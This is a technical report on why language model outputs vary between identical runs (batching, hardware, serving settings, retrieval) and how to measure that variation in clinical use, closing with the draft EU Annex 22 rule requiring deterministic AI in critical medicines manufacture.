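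The result of a long addition on a computer can depend on the order of the steps, because the computer rounds as it goes. For example, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because 0.1 + 1e20 needs 22 digits and the usual format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. But 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1, because the large numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in random orders 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, although the exact answer was zero. Language models usually run in formats that keep far fewer than 16 digits, and each token takes billions of such operations.

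Rounding does not by itself make a computer unpredictable, because the same additions in the same order produce the same errors. Something must also change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab thinks the common explanation, that the parallel cores of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that runs most language models, finish in an unpredictable order, mostly fails to account for the variation. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results, and it notes that the calculations a model uses to generate text don't depend on which core finishes first.

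### Other users' traffic

The order of the calculations changes mostly because the batch size changes. A GPU is most efficient when it works on many requests at once, so servers group them into batches, and requests join and leave a batch between one token and the next. The GPU's software then divides the work in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, that a GPU must add. If the row is alone in its batch, two processors share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other rows arrive with it, there is enough work to give each processor whole rows, and one processor adds this row from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. With the numbers 0, 0.1, 1e20 and −1e20, the first method gives 0.1 and the second gives 0, even though the row and the program are the same.

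A hosted model's output depends partly on how many other customers are using it at the same moment, which a hospital can't see. The model processes requests from different customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch can slightly change the scores it gives each possible next word. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, because the software still picks the word with the highest score, and a slight change in the scores can change which word that is. No text passes between the requests in a batch, so this is not a privacy leak.

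The shift is usually too small to matter, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that have almost the same score, and every later token depends on the one chosen. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3 235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

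Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *LLM-42* when they ran 350 requests first one at a time and then under a steady load. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common. A one-line answer is therefore more likely to come out the same twice than a long discharge summary.

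Some parts of an answer are also more likely to change than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how batching changed the probabilities of individual tokens in four models. The changes were substantial for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. This suggests that a drug name copied from a clear medication list should be fairly stable from run to run, while a judgement the chart leaves open is more likely to change.

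Server load can change a model's final answer, but it changes the text more often. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, always with greedy decoding. Load alone changed the text of the solution on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, and it changed the final answer on 33 and 16, respectively. Some answers became right while others became wrong, so accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed these changes.

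### Hardware and serving software

A different chip may divide the same work differently. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could significantly change a model's responses. Reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer, were especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. Oswald, Pérignon and colleagues also identify expert routing as a cause. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny change in a score may change which experts process it.

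*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It describes a pipeline that reads regulatory documents about medical devices and, for each requirement, produces a label (Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine), a short reason and quotations as evidence. Moving the pipeline from one Nvidia GPU model, the RTX PRO 6000, to another, the H100, with the same software and settings, changed 34 of 776 labels. In 650 of the 776 cases the model received the same prompt on both chips, and 30 of those labels still changed. Eleven days later, a second H100 machine reproduced the first H100 run exactly, so the differences came from the type of chip and not from chance.

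Server settings can also change a model's answers. Servers split long prompts into pieces so that other requests don't have to wait, and Suzuki lowered the number of prompt tokens the server could process in one step from 16,600 to 4,096. When the server received requests one at a time, all 776 outputs stayed the same. When it received eight at once, the text of 122 outputs changed in one run and 114 in another, because how the server split each prompt then depended on the other requests. Prompts that contain a patient's chart are long enough for this to be a practical concern.

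### Text recognition and retrieval

Many clinical tools process documents before they call the main model, and the results of these steps can vary too. Scanned letters go through optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of a page into text, often using a separate model. Suzuki switched off the protection against batch effects for this step alone and processed 16 documents at a time. The recognised text changed for 13 of 42 documents with scanned pages and for none of the 294 that already contained digital text. If OCR misreads a digit, the error enters the prompt as part of the record.

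Retrieval often relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning, to find the passages closest to a question. Without the same protection, the embeddings differed between runs for nearly all of Suzuki's 337 documents. The search added further variation. Many search programs are approximate, meaning that they examine only part of a collection to save time, and their results depend on how the index was built. When Suzuki rebuilt one such index from the same embeddings but with the documents in reverse order, only 5 of 33 questions still retrieved the same six passages in the same order.

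This problem has simple remedies. When Suzuki raised the program's search depth from its default of 10 to 100 or more, every rebuild gave the same results. The pipeline avoided approximate search by scoring every passage in the relevant device's documents, and a single patient's chart is probably small enough to search the same way. Keyword search can also be inconsistent. Splitting a keyword index into three parts changed the results for 30 of the 33 questions.

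A patient's chart can also change between two requests for a summary. If the laboratory files a new potassium result in between, the model receives different input the second time, so a test of repeatability has to use a frozen copy of the chart.

### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

Batch-invariant computation fixes the order of additions regardless of batch size. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the GPU would always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even when it had enough other rows to keep it busy. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of calculation in a language model that involve long sums, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical.

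Suzuki tested the same remedy by changing only the batch invariance setting. Eight senders at a time sent 70 prompts, five times each, to one server running Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. With batch invariance on, each prompt gave the same output all five times, and all 350 outputs matched those from an earlier run with one sender. With it off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. A second model, Qwen3 32B, showed the same pattern. A third, Qwen3.8 27B, could not run in the batch-invariant mode, so a hospital that wants this property may have fewer models to choose from.

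The price is speed, because the software can no longer pick the fastest method for each batch. Published measurements of the cost vary widely:

| Measured by | Set-up | Cost of a fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki | 350 assessments of documents, eight senders | 66 minutes instead of 56 (18% longer) |
| LMSYS | 256 requests in SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% longer on average |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short requests | 42 seconds instead of 26, and 55 before improvements |
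| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needs repeatable output | 56% fewer tokens per second for all 11 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Large models under realistic traffic | Up to 74% less throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of two common serving programs | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token |

These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models, chips and kinds of traffic. Hospitals should expect the higher figures on a busy server shared by many users, partly because, as Gond and colleagues found, one request that needs a repeatable answer puts the whole batch into the slow mode.

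Engineers have considerably reduced the extra computing time for repeatable output during 2026. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recompute short stretches under fixed conditions and redo any that don't match, so only the requests that need repeatable output need the extra work. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill every batch up to a constant size with dummy entries. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast methods and hold constant only the few settings through which the batch affects the result, so each token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time. Their system needs tuning for the expected traffic, and it took up to four times as long when tuned for other traffic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, proved mathematically, under stated assumptions, that their server's output does not depend on other requests. Their server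 is faster than one common program's batch-invariant modes but still slower than ordinary serving.

None of this carries over from one set-up to another. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes of chip, software version, number format or number of GPUs. Xin and colleagues found that outputs from SGLang's deterministic mode changed, even with a fixed seed, in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used a different sampling method. A hospital can switch on such a mode only if it runs the model itself.

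### Fourteen commercial deployments

Suzuki also measured what an ordinary customer of the large suppliers receives. Each of the 70 prompts contained one requirement from FDA guidance and between 12,000 and 500,000 characters of public FDA documents on blood glucose meters. Suzuki sent the prompts to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, such as the developer's own API and a cloud platform, for a total of fourteen deployments. Each deployment received every prompt five times on each of two consecutive days.

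Suzuki requested temperature 0 and a fixed seed wherever the interface accepted them, but these settings had little effect on most models. Eight deployments rejected temperature 0 and sampled at their defaults. Google's four accept the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, an older Anthropic model, ran at temperature 0, and it did so through both of its routes.

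Every deployment returned different text for at least one prompt, and twelve of the fourteen changed at least one label. The counts below show how many of the 70 prompts had first-day runs that did not all match, out of five runs each.

| Deployment | Label | Cited passages | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
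| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two outputs may differ only in wording, but changes to the label or the quoted passage matter more because a reviewer acts on them. One requirement was at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 labeled it Satisfied and quoted a precision study with ten meters. In the next, it labeled it Not satisfied and quoted a different study in the same document, with five meters and two replicates each. The other three runs returned Cannot determine. Reversals between Satisfied and Not satisfied were the exception. Across all the deployments, a prompt's label changed 101 times on the first day, and 81 of those changes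 were to or from Cannot determine.

The quoted evidence changed more often than the label in twelve of the fourteen deployments, up to three times as often, and never less often. When a tool relies on citations to make its output checkable, two clinicians who ask the same question may therefore get the same conclusion with different passages cited for it, and one of those passages may support it less well.

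Two obvious remedies did little to make answers consistent. Eight deployments allow the customer to reduce the hidden reasoning that comes before an answer. With less reasoning, the number of prompts with changing labels rose in seven of the eight, and for GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's API it rose from 14 to 42 of 70, although a shorter chain of reasoning ought to leave fewer places for runs to diverge. Suzuki also tried much shorter prompts, with six retrieved passages instead of whole documents. Nine of the fourteen deployments still changed their output on 48 or 49 of 49 prompts. Three, all smaller models, gave identical outputs within the first day, but one of them varied on the second.

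The table also shows that Claude Haiku 4.5 varied far more through Anthropic's own API than through Amazon's platform, with the same version and settings, so a validation report that lists only the model doesn't identify the system tested. Results could also change between days. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of each day on every prompt, but on one or two prompts, depending on the route, the label changed from the first day to the second.

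Suzuki does not identify what caused the variation, because a customer can't see inside a supplier's servers. Ordinary sampling may explain much of it for the eight deployments that used their default sampling settings. The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence of consistency than they look, because a deployment that changed its answer in 45% of runs would still produce five identical runs about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

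### A pipeline that repeats byte for byte

The other half of Suzuki's work tested whether a complete pipeline, from reading the files to writing the assessment, produces exactly the same results each time it runs. The pipeline processed 337 public documents on blood glucose meters and produced the 776 assessments mentioned above. At each stage it recorded a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that changes if a single character changes.

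Suzuki then tested whether the results would hold under different conditions. The repeat runs started from empty databases, stopped halfway and resumed, took the documents in a different order, processed up to 16 at once, and moved to another machine with the same type of GPU and to a later day. Every hash matched in every run. Four runs on a second set of documents, about infusion pumps, also agreed completely. The pipeline gave different labels to different devices on 19 of the 20 questions that it assessed for more than one device, so the agreement didn't come from giving one answer to everything.

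This lets a hospital trace a difference in output to its cause, which repeated sampling can't do. If an output differs after a change of prompt or hardware, the change caused the difference, and the first hash that doesn't match shows the stage at which it arose. The configuration record therefore needs entries that few people would think to include, such as the type of GPU and the number of prompt tokens per step.

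The evidence has limits for clinical use. The documents were public regulatory files rather than patient records, which are messier and full of abbreviations. Suzuki did not measure accuracy, and the pipeline used one family of models for its judgements, on a single GPU. Suzuki also works for GFLOPS, the company that sells the pipeline, and is the inventor on a provisional patent application for it. Nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the result. These are reasons for caution about the pipeline, but the variation in hosted models is easier to accept because other researchers have found it too.

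### Other studies of repeated calls

Rover, Siqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, ran 4,104 experiments with eight models and five API suppliers. At temperature zero with fixed seeds, hosted models reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time and local models 95.6%. Running a model locally does not guarantee repeatable output. Suzuki's own server varied on most prompts when several requests arrived together without batch invariance. Test machines often handle no other requests, so a pilot with one user may look more repeatable than the same server when the whole hospital is using it.

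*SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* compared prompts for depression screening and ran 400 cases five times at temperature zero. A GPT model's decisions were inconsistent on 15.5% of cases and a Gemini model's on 1.0%. Raising the temperature to 0.1 made almost no difference to either model. The two scored nearly the same on the study's measure of accuracy, 0.736 and 0.730, so comparing them on accuracy alone would have missed the fifteenfold difference in consistency.

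*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* compared diagnoses of vignettes at temperatures 0 and 0.1 and found 97.5% agreement across 1,536 pairs. The comparison left out two Claude configurations because the supplier had already retired those versions. By contrast, *Same child, different risk* found that models reversed decisions about childhood obesity on identical prompts. It attributes this to sampling and to small numerical changes that tip a model between two interpretations with similar scores.

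Averages can hide this kind of variation. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* reports three runs of a model on cases of patients awaiting knee replacement. Overall performance was similar each time, but any two runs agreed on only 95.1% to 96.6% of 408 individual classifications, so 14 to 20 classifications differed between them.

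## How to measure variation between runs

How consistent a model looks depends on what the tester counts as a difference. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, asked five small models 100 consumer health questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and the question set, 76% to 99% of the answers were different texts. Yet the ten answers to a question scored 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The measures in use range from strict to loose, and none captures everything that matters to a clinician.

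### Identical text

The strictest test is whether two outputs match character for character. It needs no judgement and is good at detecting changes in the system. Buskila loosened the test by ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation. This is sensible for general prose but dangerous for prescriptions, because removing the decimal point can turn "2.5 mg" into "25 mg".

The exact-match test counts every paraphrase as a disagreement. When asked about afibrinogenemia, a rare bleeding disorder, one of Buskila's models gave ten different texts with nearly the same content. Identical text can also reflect a model's tendency to repeat its wording. In Lee (2026), *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only 33 different texts in 120 prescriptions at temperature zero, while GPT-4.1 varied its wording but kept the meaning the same.

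### Identical labels

If the output is a category, such as "urgent" or "routine", testers can ignore the wording and compare only the label. This method misses changes in the reasons or evidence behind the label, and it works badly if the labels are too coarse.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks five times each on a simulated record system, where a model acts as an agent that can order tests and medication. With Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7, 43 tasks led to an order in at least one run, and in all 43 the set of orders differed between runs. In 28 of them, the runs that placed an order differed in the code, value or dose recorded. In 22 of the 43, the usual pass-or-fail benchmark label was the same in every run, almost always because the agent failed in a different way each time. The models tested were small and compressed and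 failed most tasks, and the researchers accept that a leading model might show none of this variation. A hospital testing an agent should still compare the orders themselves between runs.

### The chance that two runs disagree

Suppose five runs give the labels A, A, A, A and B. Five runs make ten pairs, and the B run belongs to four of them, so 4 of 10 pairs differ and the pairwise disagreement is 0.4. In general, for R runs in which label c appears n_c times:

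disagreement = 1 − Σ n_c (n_c − 1) / (R (R − 1))

If four of five runs give one label and the fifth gives another, the proportion of pairs of runs that disagree is 1 − (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. This estimates how often two clinicians who make the same request would receive different labels.

The simpler measure, the share of cases in which any run differs, rises with the number of runs. If a model gives the minority label one time in five, three runs will include a disagreement 48% of the time, five runs 67% and ten runs 89%. The expected pairwise disagreement is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% however many runs the tester pays for. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore reported both:

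| Model and temperature | Tasks whose orders differed at least once in five runs | Pairs of runs whose orders differed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 0.05 | 3 of 20 | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B, 0.7 | 10 of 20 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.05 | 11 of 21 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 | 43 of 43 | 78% |

Pairwise disagreement treats all differences alike, so "urgent" against "soon" counts as much as "urgent" against "routine". An average over many cases also doesn't show which cases the runs disagree on. A figure of 5% could mean a little disagreement on every case, or an even split between two answers on one case in ten and full agreement on the rest.

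### Agreement corrected for chance

Runs can agree often simply because one label is common. Suppose a model marks 5% of patients' messages as urgent. Two runs that sorted messages at random in those proportions would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, and Fleiss's version for more than two runs, correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

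If the two runs agree on 95% of messages, κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47, a mediocre value. If half of the messages were urgent, the same 95% agreement would give a κ of 0.90. Because κ depends on the mix of cases, two hospitals can't compare κ values without also comparing their mixes.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In its simplest form, it is the variance between cases divided by the sum of the variances between cases and between runs. The ICC can be high even when κ is low. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models graded learners' summaries of fictitious patients five times. Every ICC was at least 0.88, but κ ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. This is probably because a one-point difference counts as complete disagreement in κ but barely lowers the ICC if the summaries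 vary widely in quality.

Either coefficient can also mask inconsistency on particular types of error. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, five models had ICCs of 0.82 to 0.95 over two rounds. The two least consistent models varied most on drug interactions and on drugs that didn't match the diagnosis, which are errors a pharmacist would particularly want to catch.

### Similarity of meaning

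Free text has no label to compare, so researchers often turn each output into an embedding, as retrieval software does with passages. They then calculate the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Shyr and colleagues built two scores on this:

- Semantic repeatability: S = the average of cos(eᵣ, eₛ) over all pairs of runs r and s with the same prompt, where eᵣ is the embedding of run r.
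- Semantic reproducibility: S = the average of cos(ē_p, ē_q) over all pairs of prompts p and q, where ē_p is the average embedding of all runs with prompt p.

Both are rescaled as (S + 1) / 2, so two unrelated texts score 0.5 and a reported 0.93 is a cosine of 0.86.

The reproducibility score averages the runs for each prompt before comparing prompts, which can conceal the variation it is supposed to measure. If a model answers 25 mg half the time and 50 mg half the time under each of two prompts, the averages are the same and reproducibility is perfect, but two clinicians would often get different doses. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, acknowledge that averaging may inflate the score. They found that GPT-5 scored 0.962 for reproducibility and 0.932 for repeatability, which would imply that rewording a question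 makes the answers more alike.

A larger problem for clinical use is that embeddings represent numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% or 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. The test sentences were financial, but Deng and colleagues point out that blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 pose the same problem. A dose that changes from "5 mg" to "50 mg" would too.

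Averaging over pairs then makes the error even harder to detect. If one of ten runs has the wrong dose, it affects 9 of the 45 pairs. If each of those pairs has a cosine similarity of 0.98 and the rest have 1, the average is 0.996.

Negation causes similar trouble. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), even the best language model tended to overrate the similarity of two reports that differed by a single negation. Shyr and colleagues also removed filler words such as "the" before calculating their scores. Many standard lists of filler words include "no" and "not", so a hospital that copies this step should check its list for these words first.

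People can instead judge whether the outputs mean the same thing. In *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, two experts read five answers to each of 79 questions and judged whether a patient would understand all five the same way. That is closer to what a hospital wants to know, but it takes expert time. A quicker compromise is to extract the drug, dose, frequency and allergies from each output, compare those fields as labels, and use similarity scores for the remaining prose.

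### Spread of token probabilities

The loosest measure doesn't compare outputs at all. It uses entropy, which describes how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain. For the "metoprolol 25 mg" example at T = 1, with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, it is 1.20. Shyr and colleagues kept the k = 30 likeliest tokens at each position, for which the maximum is log₂ 30 = 4.91, and defined two more scores:

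- Internal repeatability: 1 − H̄ / log₂ k, where H̄ is the average entropy over all positions and runs.
- Internal reproducibility: 1 − D / log₂ k, where D is the average absolute difference in H̄ between pairs of prompts.

Despite their names, these scores can miss large differences between answers. Suppose only one token is possible at every position in a 300-token note except the dose, where "25" and "50" are equally likely. The note's internal repeatability is above 0.999, yet half the notes have the wrong dose. A model that gives pneumonia a probability of 1 under one prompt and heart failure a probability of 1 under another has perfect internal reproducibility. Entropy is more useful when calculated at each position, where it shows which words are most likely to change. A hospital can calculate it only if the supplier returns token probabilities, and some don't.

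### Consistency and accuracy

Shyr and colleagues applied all four scores to 518 exam questions and 90 rare-disease cases. They tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 1B with five prompts, one each for step-by-step, differential, intuitive, analytic and Bayesian reasoning. The repeated runs, at a temperature of 0.5, produced 912,000 outputs.

Scores varied less between prompts on the rare-disease cases than on the exam questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that complex cases leave the model less room to vary, or that the model falls back on generic reasoning when a case is unlike anything in its training. Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest of the three models, had the highest semantic reproducibility. This result is a reason for caution about the measure, because a model that gave every patient the same vague answer would score perfectly.

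Consistency could be compared with accuracy only for ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, using physicians' gradings from an earlier study. Correct answers had higher internal repeatability under the intuitive prompt, but repeatability was no higher for correct answers under the other four prompts. Reproducibility showed no link with accuracy. This is limited evidence that consistency and accuracy are independent, but *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) also found them to be independent on clinical questions. It warns that people may take a repeated wrong answer as a sign of confidence, which is a risk if clinicians check an answer by asking again.

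Newer models have high similarity scores too. Dalla Pria and colleagues ran 15 public questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times each, plus five rewordings. All four average scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were between 0.93 and 0.97. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, and general questions about bird flu are easier to answer consistently than questions about one patient's chart.

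Better models have made average scores very stable, but the answer to an individual question still changes often. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), which tests a system that searches for clinical evidence before answering, reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points. On the stricter measure of agreement across all five runs, the set of answers was identical for only 30% to 75% of questions, depending on the benchmark and on whether the model searched for evidence or was given it.

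### Rewording, tone and irrelevant detail

Shyr and colleagues changed the instructions on purpose, but in a clinic the wording varies naturally because one patient is brisk and another is anxious. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects advice in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They used GPT-4o to rewrite clinical cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, making the language more colourful, or making the patient sound unsure. Five models and ten physicians then made separate yes-or-no decisions about whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen, and needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

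On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did (90.5%). Rewording the cases in colourful language reduced GPT-4o's agreement by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 16. Models also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording often made this worse.

Rewriting may accidentally change a case's clinical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. In these cases, physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen2.5's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1 32B's by 14.2. MedGemma 27B lost only 1.3 points, but it had the lowest starting accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the physicians, because the cases were selected for the stability of their majority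 decision. The models are also well behind today's best, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that models' treatment recommendations shifted when gender or style changed, while people's mostly stayed the same. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) report that reviewers working with the software company John Snow Labs saw models change their advice after demographic edits that gave no clinical reason for the change.

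A hospital testing whether rewording a case changes a model's label needs to separate that effect from the variation between runs of the same wording. If two wordings give different labels in 15% of pairs, but two runs of the same wording differ in 10%, rewording adds only about 5 percentage points. Gourabathina and colleagues reduced the variation between runs by running each case three times and taking the majority answer.

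### Precision studies in clinical laboratories

Laboratories solved a simpler version of this problem long ago. A widely used design, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute's guideline EP05, measures the same sample twice in each of two runs a day for 20 days, which gives 80 results. The laboratory then works out how much of the variation arises within a run, between runs and between days. The variances add:

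total variance = within-run + between-run + between-day

Suppose the standard deviations for a potassium sample at 4.0 mmol/L are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.04 mmol/L. The total is √(0.0025 + 0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.07 mmol/L, or 1.8% of the value. Laboratories often judge this against the natural variation of potassium in one healthy person, which is roughly 4%. A common target is for the test's variation to be at most half of that, so 1.8% passes.

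Spreading the runs over different days matters for language models as well. If five runs on Monday all return "urgent" and five on Tuesday all return "routine", pairwise disagreement is zero within each day, but all 25 pairs with one run from each day differ. Suzuki saw a milder form of this in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Testers should therefore report disagreement within days and between days separately. The same calculation works for two servers or two hospitals.

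Laboratories also choose samples near the values at which treatment changes, because a small error there alters a decision. For a language model, the equivalent is a patient chart on which the right answer is a close call. A laboratory can use a potassium sample at 4.0 to predict how its test will perform on other samples near 4.0, but a model's performance on one patient's chart is a poor guide to its performance on the next. A hospital therefore learns more from adding cases than from adding runs, and the number of cases it needs depends on the error rate it must detect.

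### How much clinicians disagree

The natural comparison for a model's variation is the variation among the people who would otherwise do the work. Figures from Gourabathina and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If each physician's own vote counted towards the three-person majority, as seems likely, then 9.5% of individual votes were in the minority. That means about 28% of decisions split two to one, and two physicians picked at random disagreed about 19% of the time. If two runs of a model disagreed on 10% of the same cases, the model would vary less than the physicians did.

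Averages can also hide differences on individual items. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared models' accuracy in extracting facts from medical reports with the agreement between human annotators, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 in the four tasks where the researchers measured it. The best models came close to the annotators on average. For Czech sarcoma reports, the model scored 0.76 and the annotators 0.78. But on whether the tumour showed necrosis (dead tissue), the model scored 0.62 and the annotators 0.88, while on vascular invasion the model did better. The human figures often came from few raters and a small subset of reports.

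It is fairer to compare a model's repeatability with that of one clinician who sees the same case twice. Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, had 49 US pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% of the time for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. A model that changed its label on one case in five would be much more consistent than these pathologists on atypia, but on invasive cancer it would change its label two and a half times as often as they did.

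## Whether regulated use requires identical outputs

A draft European rule on medicines manufacture limits the most important uses of AI to models that return identical outputs for identical inputs, which excludes language models from those uses. The draft is the clearest official statement of the view that regulated use requires identical outputs. The US and EU rules on medical devices contain no such condition, and hospitals accept that a pathologist may read the same slide differently a year later.

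### The draft rule for medicines manufacture

*Annex 22* is a six-page draft that European inspectors wrote with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside the EU. It would add to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which drug makers follow so that every batch has the right identity, strength and purity.

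The draft applies to "critical" uses, meaning those with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model in such a use must be static, meaning it does not keep learning, and deterministic, meaning it gives the same output for the same input. Generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical work, staff may use them if qualified people are responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose.

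The rule covers the manufacture of medicines, so it does not apply to a note drafter, a record summariser or a tool that advises patients. A hospital would fall under it only if it makes medicines itself under a manufacturing authorisation, as some hospital pharmacies do.

The draft gives no reason for the identical-output condition. Drapeau (2026) offers a plausible one in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. He argues that validation depends on continuity, since yesterday's test is evidence about today's system only if the system has stayed sufficiently similar. A system that can answer the same input in two ways weakens that link, because a passed test shows only what it did on one occasion. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group is revising the text, points to another concern in the expert questions published with its *Multistakeholder workshop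 on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development*. In some parts of manufacturing, defects are hard to detect and their effect on patients is large. For example, nobody can see that a tablet contains half its dose, and wrongly releasing one batch affects everyone who takes a tablet from it.

The argument from this condition to a ban on language models is weaker. The draft presents the ban as a consequence of the condition, but Suzuki's pipeline used a language model and met the condition. The draft would still bar such a pipeline because it excludes language models by name.

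Drapeau argues that a language model would also struggle with other clauses:

- The manufacturer must show that its test cases played no part in training, which it can't do for a model that another company trained on text it won't disclose.
- The manufacturer must record which features led to a decision, but a language model's account of its reasons is simply more generated text.
- The system should flag low-confidence answers as undecided, but a token's probability is not the probability that a statement is true.
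- The manufacturer must control changes, but the supplier of a hosted model can make changes that the manufacturer never sees.

None of these problems comes from variation between runs. Determinism seems to be a proxy for several more important properties, and a model can be deterministic without having any of them.

### Industry's objections and the EMA workshop

The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. ISPE (2025), the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, asked regulators to allow probabilistic and generative models in critical uses where a risk assessment justifies them. It objected that the draft sorts uses into critical and non-critical, although international guidance on quality risk treats risk as a matter of degree. It also objected that the sorting depends on the phrase "direct impact", which the draft never defines. The second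 objection seems right, because someone who uses a language model to summarise complaints about a drug could argue either way about whether the impact is direct.

ISPE is less convincing on measurement. It suggests metrics for generative models, including coherence, relevance and the Brier score. A paragraph can be coherent and relevant and still contain the wrong dose. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, so it needs a stated probability, which a paragraph of text doesn't have.

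Industry groups repeated the request at a meeting in February 2026, according to EMA's notes (2026). *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, told O'Connell in May that the drafters were deciding whether the text could judge a model by its impact on quality and patients instead of by whether it is deterministic or probabilistic. They were also deciding how to reduce the risks.

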